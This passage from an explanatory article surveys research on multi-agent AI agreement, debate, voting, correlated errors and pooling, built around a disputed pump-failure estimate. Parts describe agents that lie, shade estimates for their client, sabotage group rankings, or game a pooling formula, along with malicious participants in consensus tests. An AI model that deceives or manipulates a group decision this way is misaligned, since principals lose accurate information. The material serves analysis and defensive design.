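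For a gap of five points on all but a tenth of the days, the limit is 4,000 rounds, which is a lot even for a worst case. If the agents exchange only the action each thinks best, and stop when each considers the other's choice nearly as good as its own, the limit falls to 1/(*εδ*). That is 200 rounds with the same two tolerances, where *ε* is now measured on a utility scale from 0 to 1. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to turn any existing model into a party that approximately meets the condition, whoever it talks to.

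A utility and an insurer could use the condition as a test, because they can check it against past outcomes. An agent that shades its estimates in its client's favour will fail, because on the days when it insisted on 2%, pumps will have broken down more often than that. But the test requires a long history, since failures are rare and each combination of numbers needs many days of data. The guarantee covers a single conversation only if both parties are Bayesians who share a correct prior, which brings back the assumptions that the method was meant to remove.

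### Reconcile: testing the cases where two models differ

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) uses disagreements between models as data. Nobody can measure the probability that one particular pump fails today, because the day happens only once. But if two models often disagree, the cases on which they disagree form a group whose failure rate can be measured.

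Suppose both companies accept the same records of 10,000 pump-days. On 500 of those days, A's model gives lower estimates than B's, averaging 2% against B's 20%. The true failure rate for that group must be at least nine points from one of these averages, so the records will contradict at least one model. If the pumps failed on 60 of the 500 days (12%, with a sampling error of about 1.5 points), both models are wrong about this group. The Reconcile procedure adds 10 points to A's predictions for those days, which lowers their mean squared error by 0.10² = 0.01. B's model still averages 20% there, so a later round subtracts 8 points from its predictions. Days on which A gives the higher estimate go into a separate group because the differences would otherwise cancel out.

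Every correction makes one of the models more accurate, and error can't fall below zero, so the process ends soon, with two models that agree on almost every case. The amount of data it needs doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. If the utility says its model is as good as the insurer's and the choice between them is a matter of taste, Reconcile is a strong answer, because a large disagreement between two equally accurate models can be used to build a more accurate one.

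The parties have to agree on the data, and there has to be enough of it. Even then, the models may still differ on a few cases at the end. Roth and colleagues imagine a man named Kasey who is one of the 1% on whom the models disagree and who has no reason to care that they agree on the other 99%. They can't say what his true probability is. They answer that such cases are few enough to send to a panel of experts, or to settle by giving people like Kasey the more favourable prediction.

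The procedure guarantees that the two models will agree, but not that they will be right. If it rains on half of all days at random, the outcomes can't show whether the chance of rain was 50% every day, as a model might predict, or each day's weather was fixed in advance. The corrections always move the models towards the truth, but they stop as soon as the two agree, when both may still be far from it.

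### Two coins

An example with two coins shows how little an agreement can be worth. A and B each see a different fair coin, and each estimates the probability that the coins match. A has seen heads, and B's coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so A says 50%. B says 50% for the same reason. They have a common prior, they are honest, and their estimates are identical and common knowledge, so they satisfy Aumann's theorem before the conversation starts. Yet their two observations together determine the answer. Announcing 50% again doesn't help, since each would have said 50% whichever side it saw. If A instead told B that its coin was heads, that one bit would let B answer with certainty.

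*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) introduces a condition under which agreement does imply accuracy. The agents' information must be substitutes, which means roughly that what one agent knows is less useful to someone who already knows what the other knows. Two vibration sensors on the same bearing are substitutes. The coins are the opposite extreme, because seeing one is useless unless you also see the other. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that under a version of this condition, a protocol by Aaronson brings both agents close to the answer they would reach with all the evidence, and that once they are close to agreement they stay fairly close. Without the condition, they can nearly agree for many rounds and then diverge sharply.

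Agreement guarantees less under weaker conditions. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) proves that, for any prior, when two Bayesians agree, their estimate is at least as accurate as the best linear function of their combined evidence. A linear function adds up the pieces of evidence, each with a fixed weight. In the coin example, the best linear function is a constant 50%, so the guarantee holds but is useless. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) finds that the benefit of agreement can fall exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

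Many facts about machinery are alarming only in combination. Agent A may know that the operator plans to run the pump at double speed tonight, while agent B knows that the pump's type of bearing fails at that speed. Without the other's fact, each agent could honestly estimate a 2% chance of failure, and they could agree to leave the pump running. Nobody could tell from the two estimates that the agents' combined knowledge predicts a failure.

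### Facts that only one agent holds

Language models do badly when a group needs a fact that only one member has. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with "hidden profiles", a type of task that psychologists devised for people. Groups of four agents chose between two options in hiring, investment or property buying. The facts they shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. In each of 400 episodes per model, the agents discussed the case and then voted. A majority chose the right option about 85% of the time in groups running on Mythos 5, and 17% to 36% of the time in groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

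So the models could draw the right conclusion from the evidence, but the groups failed to put that evidence together. Tossing one coin for the whole group would have scored 50%, so most of these discussions did worse than chance. The low scores show that four agents can agree for reasons that any one of them, fully informed, would have rejected, but they don't show that discussion usually does harm, because the task is built to mislead. Human groups have the same trouble. They talk about what everybody already knows, and members with facts the others lack keep quiet or give up once a consensus forms.

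Telling agents to give dissenters more weight would make them more vulnerable to dissenters who lie. Another of Anthropic's experiments measured how well agents cope with a liar. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. It relied entirely on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener about the lying, but because the reports overlapped, a lie would sooner or later contradict an honest report. As the lying became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to as low as 62%.

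An agent that trusts the consensus over a lone dissenter does badly on the hidden profile task, and one that believes everybody does badly on the lying scout task. Making a model generally more trusting or more suspicious would therefore fix one failure but worsen the other. The model has to judge each source separately. Mythos 5 did best at both tasks, which suggests that this skill improves with capability. However, Anthropic tested only its own models, and the scouts were scripts. A paid adversary who read the listener's earlier decisions could lie more cleverly than a script.

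### Following the majority

Agents also converge when there are no facts to discuss. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, a preprint whose revised version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026, gave each agent in a group one of two arbitrary opinions at random. The program then picked one agent at a time, showed it the current opinions of all the others, and asked it to choose again. Neither opinion was better than the other. If *m* is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the probability that an agent chooses the first was close to

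*P*(*m*) = ½ [tanh(*βm*) + 1].

The number *β*, called the majority force, differs between models. In a group split 30 to 20, *m* is 0.2. An agent with *β* = 1 then chooses the larger side about 60% of the time, as often as if it had copied a random member of the group. With *β* = 3, it does so 77% of the time. Small leads therefore tend to grow when *β* is above 1. When *β* is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents, the whole group soon agrees.

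For most models, the majority force weakened as groups grew, until full agreement became very unlikely. This happened at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, while the force for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still far above the threshold at 1,000. These models are now old, but the more capable ones tended to agree in larger groups. Even where size makes full agreement less likely, it gives little protection against a bad consensus. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception, arguing that agents in a large group have trouble seeing which side has a slight lead but follow a three-to-one majority at any group size.

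An agent that copies the majority when the choice is arbitrary isn't making a mistake, because no option is better. Other studies come closer to a real dispute. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents started with conflicting preferences and still followed their neighbours, GPT-5.6 Sol especially strongly. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol reached consensus in only 18 of 30 runs on one type of network. Groups can get stuck when each agent is surrounded by a local majority for its own side. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared language models with people on a task with better and worse answers. The models moved towards their peers more strongly than the people did, and one switch to a worse majority answer could be enough to turn a group's gain from discussion into a loss.

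With only A and B in the conversation, neither side can outnumber the other. The utility can outnumber the insurer if it brings in its maintenance, scheduling and safety agents and the insurer still has only B. B may then change its estimate just because three agents say 2%, even if all three got the figure from the same report.

### Diluting the expert

When agents disagree about a quantity, they often settle on a value between their estimates, which makes the result less accurate if one of them knows the answer. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El et al., 2026) tested teams of four agents on two exercises in which people rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. One member of each team received the official experts' reasoning. After four rounds of discussion, the teams' rankings had 79% more error than that member's own ranking in the moon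 exercise and 56% more in the sea exercise. Telling the teams who the expert was, with prompts tuned to encourage deference, made no real difference (82% and 59%). Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

In one transcript, the expert explains that a portable heater is little use because the crew will be on the lit side of the moon in heated suits. Another agent grants the point but proposes moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. In the moon exercise, and in a third exercise about choosing a student president, teams that compromised more did worse and teams whose members deferred did better. Teams of eight also lost more of the expert's advantage than teams of two. The habit of compromising also meant that an agent told to sabotage the ranking did little damage. These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both small and old, so the size of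 the effect may not carry over to current models.

The second half of the study used stronger models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 100 questions from each of five tests. SimpleQA consists of questions with short factual answers, and MATH-500 consists of mathematics problems.

| Test | Vote without discussion | Discussion | Discussion, expert named | Best single model | At least one member right |
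|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83% | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

The results from Pappu and colleagues support the finding that, without a reliable sign of who knows best, a discussion adds little to asking the strongest member. Their table doesn't support their broader conclusion that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of their expert even when they know who it is. Those percentages compare teams that did not know the expert with the table's last column, an ideal score that assumes somebody picks the right member for every question. Teams that knew the expert fell 4% to 24% short of this ideal and beat the best single model on four of the five tests. Teams that didn't know came close to the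 best single model on four tests and fell well behind it on MATH-500.

Compromising would be particularly odd in the pump case. An estimate of 11% is a fair summary while nobody knows whether the vibration reading is real, but the estimate should be 21% if the reading is real and 1% if it isn't. Compromising also removes the disagreement that would have prompted somebody to test the sensor.

### Debate compared with a simple vote

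In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own for a few rounds and then vote. No judge decides the outcome, unlike in the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed. The obvious baseline is a vote on the models' first answers.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares a single agent with voting and debate among five copies of a small model, on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, the single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, the vote 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Adding more rounds usually lowered debate's accuracy.

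They also offer a mathematical explanation. An agent's belief is like an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so the agent gives the right answer 60% of the time. If it hears five answers from agents with the same belief and adds a ball for each, it adds three right and two wrong on average. The belief may rise or fall in any single debate, but its expected value stays at 60%, a property called a martingale. A vote, however, amplifies a small advantage. If there are two options and five agents are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 68% of the time. The gain is smaller when agents tend to make the same mistakes.

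The urn model includes agents' answers but not their reasons. If correct arguments are more persuasive than incorrect ones, as supporters of debate claim, correct answers tend to spread and the martingale property no longer holds. The theorem therefore can't refute that claim. It applies when agents consider only how many others give each answer, and the experiments suggest that small models do little more than that. Choi and colleagues improved their own debates by making correct answers more influential than incorrect ones.

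Later tests with small models had mostly similar results. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) used a pool of 23 models to compare three agents debating for three rounds with a vote among nine independent answers, which takes about as much computation, and debate's advantage disappeared. Practically all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange, which raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2%. Teams of different models corrected 63.7% of the wrong majorities they started with, and teams of identical models corrected 42.9%, so debate does correct mistakes, but extra votes can do so with no more computation. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found that debate among identical small models used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as letting each model check its own work, for equal or lower accuracy. In the worst configuration, agents adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time.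 *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

Two results point the other way. In Pappu and colleagues' table, discussion beat a vote on all five tests, and on Humanity's Last Exam it doubled the score. Those teams combined strong and weak models, and a plain vote gives the weak ones equal weight. The comparison didn't equalise computation, so part of the gain may have come from using more of it. The Decoder's article *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes tests that did equalise it. In those tests, a single agent was nearly always as good as any team, except when the researchers had badly corrupted the input text. Among the teams, those that used debate performed best.

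These debates don't settle what A and B should do, because every participant had the same question and no private evidence. A vote can't reveal that one agent has seen heads and the other tails. The experiments give good reason to doubt that exchanging opinions for several rounds improves them, but they give no reason to avoid exchanging evidence.

### Checks before acting on an agreement

The easiest precaution is to collect private answers first. Each agent files its estimate, evidence and reasons in the shared record, and neither can see the other's entry until both are in. If A and B both filed 3%, they reached it separately, which is stronger evidence than agreeing on 3% after an hour of conversation. Private answers also preserve a correct minority view. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that in some configurations, the share of cases where at least one agent had produced the right answer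 was up to 32.3 percentage points higher than the share the final vote got right, so a group's discarded answers are worth rechecking.

In the coin example, both agents would still file 50% if they answered privately, so each has to disclose the evidence that the other lacks. Each agent should list everything it consulted, including items that seemed unimportant, because the planned pump speed looks unimportant until someone considers it together with the type of bearing. A program can compare the two lists and mark the items that appear on only one. Both agents then read the marked items and estimate again. If a company wants to keep a document secret, the agent can at least record that it exists, so that the principals know the agreement rests on incomplete evidence. Because a source may lie, as the scout did, the agents should also record where each item came from and prefer items that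 a second source can confirm.

Finally, an agent that changes its estimate should record the old estimate, the new one and the information that caused the change. The principals can then check whether the size of the change fits the reason. For example, a positive result from the technician's meter should move A from 2% to 11%, as the agreed likelihood ratio implies. A might instead move to 11% when the only new information is B's estimate of 20%. This can be reasonable, since Aumann's agents update only on each other's estimates, but the change is only as reliable as B's record of calibration. The principals should then count the agreement as B's opinion alone.

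An agent's stated reason for changing its mind may not be the real one, so A's owner should also test it. Bertalanič and Fortuna included a control in which agents received reasoning taken from unrelated problems. A's owner can similarly rerun A with B's 20% attached to an explanation about a different pump. If A moves just as far, B's argument did not cause the change, and the technician should still test the sensor.

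## Combining conclusions when no agreement is reached

A and B may still disagree when the 14:00 deadline is close and the technician has no test left to run. Their principals can then combine the conclusions by a rule, without either agent changing its conclusion. The rule can be a vote for yes-or-no answers or, for probabilities, pooling, which turns several estimates into one with a fixed formula. A vote between A and B would end in a tie, so the principals would have to add other systems, such as an agent run by the pump's manufacturer. How much the extra systems help depends mostly on whether they make the same mistakes as the others.

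### Majority voting

Suppose three systems are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

If three systems are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err together, the vote is no more accurate than one system alone. If they share a single answer in half of all cases and answer independently in the other half, the vote is right 84.8% of the time.

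The Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, extends the independent case. If every voter is right more than half the time and errors are independent, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a common correction for errors that are not independent. Let *n* systems vote, and let *ρ* be the average correlation between two systems' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the systems always err together. The number of effective votes is then

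*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6 independent votes, and no number of votes can count as more than 1/*ρ*, or about 3.3. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, but it doesn't give the majority's accuracy.

### Language models share many of their mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both answered wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

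Later work has measured whole panels, mostly of models acting as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had them pick the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used judges to check product data for online shops, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) collected rough numerical estimates.

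| Panel | Source | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models from 7 families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 10 judges built from 5 small open models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 judge configurations | *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 30 estimates from different small models | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.59 | 1.65 |

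Adding models to the panel hardly changes this. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models provided only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. Choosing models from different companies is not enough either. The three frontier models in the table come from different developers, yet they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Voting helps even less when the voters are copies of one model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, sampled each of 28 models several times and found that repeated runs made nearly identical errors, so a majority of three runs was barely better than one. Anthropic saw the same uniformity in open-ended work, as well as in the branch names its agents chose. When asked for short fiction on any subject, several agents in several runs submitted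 a first story called "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. So if the utility runs three copies of A, they should share one vote.

### When a vote is still worth holding

Shared errors can leave a panel no better than its best member. A majority vote of Kohli's nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time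 on average.

Majority voting among the newest models has had mixed results. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the three frontier judges averaged 92% accuracy on one set of response pairs, and their majority vote scored 93.3%. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have reached about 98%. On a second set, about the safety of responses, the judges averaged 71% and their majority vote scored 68%.

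Voting has worked better in other studies. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members, even though it was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared two ways to choose among 12 candidate solutions to competition mathematics problems. Using one model's most common answer gave the right result for 36.7% of the problems, while following the majority of four models from different families did so for 56.7%. That test had only 30 problems, but the panel also did better on larger sets.

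The type of question explains part of the difference. A wrong answer in competition mathematics can be almost any number, so models that err rarely give the same one. Liu's four models never all gave the same wrong answer to these problems, but they did on 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of the questions in a broad multiple-choice test. The choice between running and stopping a pump has only one wrong answer, so every system that errs votes for it. Li and Hai calculate how this affects a large panel, assuming that each system's vote depends on a hidden score, part of which all the systems share. If the systems are each right 80% of the time and their scores have a correlation of 0.6, which is about what the study measured between model families, a majority of infinitely many systems would still be wrong about 14% of the time.

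Principals who add a third system should therefore pick one whose errors differ from A's and B's, which they can check on past cases. It need not be the most accurate available. In the 32-judge study, replacing some of the six best models with lower-ranked ones made the panel more accurate, because the best models largely duplicated each other. But when Hossain and colleagues added five weak models to six frontier models, the effective votes doubled while accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the three-model panel.

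### A majority may be the wrong threshold

A simple majority treats both mistakes as equally bad, but a breakdown costs 25 times as much as a stop. Suppose three independent systems each raise an alarm for 80% of failing pumps and also for 20% of sound ones. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and an all-clear has a ratio of 1/4. Starting from B's estimate of 20%, one alarm and two all-clears give odds of

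1/4 × 4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16,

which is a probability of 5.9%. That is above the 4% break-even point, so the pump should stop although two of the three systems voted to run it. If the two all-clears came from copies of one model that always answer alike, they would count once, and the odds would be back at 1 to 4.

Li and Hai tested this idea on four tasks, including deciding whether a program is correct. They chose the number of votes required based on the loss each mistake would cause, and took correlations into account. This reduced losses by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. About four fifths of the reduction came from considering the losses alone. The pump's principals already know the loss each mistake would cause, so they can get most of this benefit without measuring any correlations.

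### Voting on premises or on conclusions

Majority voting can also produce answers that contradict each other. Let C be the manufacturer's agent, and suppose all three systems agree that the pump should stop if and only if both the sensor works and vibration at the level shown would wreck the bearing.

| | The sensor works | This vibration would wreck the bearing | Stop the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
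| A (utility) | No | Yes | No |
| B (insurer) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C (manufacturer) | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each system is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that it isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider rules that turn any combination of consistent individual judgments into a group judgment. They require the group's judgments to be complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent, and closed under deduction (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). No rule can guarantee this and also satisfy three conditions:

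- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of rational individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the rule treats all propositions alike, and the result for each depends only on the individual judgments about it.

The table is enough to prove the theorem for three systems. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many systems accept it. Two systems accept the first premise, two accept the second, and two accept that the premises are not both true. The group must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them, because the group would then have to hold that each premise is false and that both are true.

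So the principals have to give up one of the conditions. They could drop anonymity and let one party decide whenever the votes conflict. Universal domain matters less if the systems' views happen to fit a pattern that keeps majority voting consistent. List and Pettit show that this is the case for an odd number of voters who can be ordered so that, on every question, all the yes votes are at one end. The group then adopts the middle voter's views. A, B and C can't be ordered this way.

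The usual choice is to drop systematicity by voting on some propositions and deriving the rest. The pump stops if A, B and C vote only on the premises, and runs if they vote only on the conclusion. If each system is right about each premise 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, then when both premises are true a premise vote stops the pump 80.3% of the time and a conclusion vote 70.5%. When only one premise is true, the premise vote stops the pump needlessly 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the conclusion vote. Since a breakdown costs so much more than a stop, voting on the premises is better for the pump. The premise vote also gives the principals a reason for the decision and shows the technician which premise is most in doubt.

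Premise voting can still give results that nobody wants. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device is effective and that the cost is bearable, so premise voting approves the sacrifice. But each employee rejects a different premise, so all three oppose it. The result also depends on which propositions count as premises, so the agreed procedure should list them.

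### Belief merging

Computer scientists had a similar problem with databases that contradict each other. Their solution, belief merging, finds the consistent position closest to all the sources taken together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a common version. It lists every position that satisfies the agreed rules, counts the propositions on which each position differs from each source, and chooses the position with the smallest total.

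In the pump case, four positions satisfy the rule that links the premises to the conclusion. A's position differs from B's on two propositions and from C's on two, for a total of 4. B's and C's positions also have totals of 4. The remaining position, that both premises are false and the pump should run, has a total of 5. The three systems' original positions therefore tie.

The tie does not settle what to do with the pump, but it shows that the votes alone give no reason to prefer one system's position. A premise vote decides the case only by giving some propositions priority. Merging methods generally assume that the sources are equally reliable, so any evidence that the manufacturer knows more about bearings would have to be added as a weight. Another version of merging minimises the largest difference from any source rather than the total difference. This protects a minority from an outcome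 far from its view, but it gives the same tie here.

### Pooling the pump estimates

List and Pettit's theorem concerns yes-or-no judgments. A and B have given probabilities, which contain more information than votes and can be combined without a third system. The plain average of their estimates is

(2% + 20%) / 2 = 11%.

Another formula takes the geometric mean of the odds, which for two agents is the square root of their product:

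√(1/49 × 1/4) = 1/14, or a probability of 6.7%.

Both results are above 4%, so the pump should stop. The principals could also give the agents unequal weights. If A's estimate has weight *w*, the weighted average is below 4% when

2*w* + 20(1 − *w*) < 4, which means *w* > 8/9.

Averaging therefore favours running the pump only if A has more than eight ninths (about 89%) of the weight. With the geometric mean, A needs about 72%.

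The geometric mean handles new evidence better than the plain average. If both agents agree that a noise has a likelihood ratio of 3, the pooled odds go from 1/14 to 3/14, whether the agents update before pooling or the principals update the pooled figure. The plain average gives 24.3% if the agents update first and 27.0% if the principals update the pooled figure, so a party could gain by choosing when to disclose evidence.

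However, the geometric mean is easier to manipulate by denying a risk. By lowering its estimate from 2% to 0.6%, A could bring the pooled figure below 4% and keep the pump running. The plain average would stay at 10% or more as long as B says 20%. But the average is easier to manipulate by exaggerating a risk, since B can stop the pump by claiming anything above 6% when A says 2%. When each agent has a client with money at stake, the choice of formula depends partly on whether to guard more against understated or overstated risks.

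Both formulas always give an estimate between the original two, but sometimes the correct estimate lies outside that range. Suppose pumps of this kind normally have a 1% chance of failing in a day, and A and B each have separate evidence of trouble. A's evidence doubled the odds of failure, from 1/99 to about 1/49, and B's multiplied them by almost 25. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both factors apply, and the odds become 99/196, a probability of 34%.

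Averaging works when many forecasters each know part of the truth, because their separate errors tend to cancel. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. The test had only 31 questions, so it could have missed a sizeable difference. Errors that models share do not cancel, which is why 30 estimates from different small models were worth fewer than two independent estimates.

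### Weights from track records

A principal who wants more weight for its own agent should be able to show that the agent's forecasts have been better. A proper scoring rule measures this in a way that rewards honesty, because a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what it believes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a failure counting as 1 and no failure as 0, so lower is better. If an agent believes that the chance of failure is *p* but reports *r*, its expected score is

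*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is smallest when *r* = *p*. An agent that believes 20% and reports 2% worsens its expected score by 0.18², or 0.0324. That penalty encourages honesty only if the agent or its owner cares more about the score than the money at stake in the dispute.

When systems vote, Bayes' rule can weight each vote by the system's track record. An independent system that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 9. One that is right 70% of the time multiplies them by 2.33, and two such systems that agree multiply them by 5.4. The 90% system's answer should therefore win even when both 70% systems vote against it. The weights should come from measured accuracy, because models' stated confidence is a poor guide. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), the best single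 model was right only about 65% of the time when its stated confidence was 80% to 90%.

Weights can't correct for correlated errors, though. Kohli tried accuracy weights and an established method that estimates each voter's error patterns. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues suggest using past cases only to choose the voting rule. With 100 labelled examples from each of eight new datasets, their method chose the plain majority every time. So if several systems have similar records, equal weights lose little accuracy. If one has clearly been better, as in the Colombian law test, it may be best to follow it alone.

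The number of outcomes needed depends on how far apart the forecasts are. If A forecasts a 2% chance of pump failure and B forecasts 20% on each of 20 separate days, and no pump fails, B's figure is hard to defend. At 20% a day, the chance of no failures would be 1.2%. But if the agents usually forecast 3% and 5%, which is enough to put them on opposite sides of the break-even point, it takes about 1,500 days to tell reliably which is closer.

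Those days also have to be comparable. Twenty days on one pump with one faulty sensor are closer to one observation than to twenty. If the operator stops the pump whenever B raises an alarm, B's most important forecasts can't be scored, because nobody learns whether the pump would have failed. Until the principals have enough outcomes from similar pumps, they should use equal weights that they agreed on beforehand, and keep these separate from any weights they bargain over.

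### Reaching one decision when a participant may lie

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone sees the same votes. If the systems exchange messages directly, a participant can send one peer a vote to run the pump and another a vote to stop it. This is a Byzantine fault, a term that covers any arbitrary or malicious behaviour by a participant. If two controllers then count different votes, one may open a valve while the other shuts off the power.

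Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport studied this problem in 1980. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) restates the main result, which is that honest participants can be sure of reaching the same decision only if there are at least 3*B* + 1 participants in total, where *B* is the number of faulty ones (not the insurer's agent). A group therefore needs at least four participants if one is faulty, and at least seven if two are.

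Three participants are not enough to tolerate one faulty participant, because an honest participant can't tell which of the others is lying. Suppose a coordinator sends an order to two controllers. The first receives "stop", but the second reports having received "run". Either the coordinator sent two different orders or the second controller is lying, and the first controller would receive the same messages in both cases.

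With a third controller, all three can report what they received and follow the majority. If one controller lies, each of the other two still has two true reports of the order. If the coordinator lies instead, sending "stop" to two controllers and "run" to the third, the controllers are all honest, so they end up with the same three reports and make the same choice. The bound assumes that nobody can prove what a peer told them. Digital signatures can relax it, because a controller can then pass on the coordinator's signed order.

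A and B alone therefore can't tolerate any fault of this kind. Adding two more of the utility's agents would bring the number to four, but the guarantee would fail if the utility were dishonest, since three of the four would then be faulty. Copies of one model cause a similar problem even if everyone is honest, because one flaw can disable them all. The principals should count agents that share a party or model as one participant, since they could fail together.

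### Two experiments with language-model agents

The theorem proves that a suitable procedure exists, but not that language models will find one by talking. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a deliberately easy task. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on any one of these numbers within 50 rounds. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. The agents ran on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

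With no faulty agent present, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Qwen3-14B agreed in 75.4% of runs when its prompt didn't mention malicious agents, but in only 59.1% when the prompt warned that there might be some. In most failures, the agents ran out of time.

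Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones, and agreement became even rarer. Again, the groups mostly failed to finish and seldom settled on a corrupted number. Yet these malicious agents were weaker than those in the theorem, because they had to send the same message to everyone. Without malicious agents, a short program would have solved the task in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number.

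Anand and Pappas tested whether a classical algorithm could help 15 honest agents, running on the small model Llama-3.2-3B, agree on a number while malicious agents tried to prevent agreement. With 15 honest agents, the theorem allows for up to seven faulty ones, but without the algorithm the groups often failed with only two. The researchers then added a program that filtered the proposals before each honest agent saw them. For each malicious agent in the group, it removed one proposal from the high end and one from the low end. The table gives the share of ten runs that ended in agreement. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is.

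| Temperature | 2 malicious agents | With filter | 4 malicious agents | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The defender doesn't need to know the exact number of malicious agents. Removing six proposals from each end led to agreement in every run with zero, two or four malicious agents. The filter made little difference in a second experiment, in which the agents could communicate only along certain links but agreed in most runs even without it.

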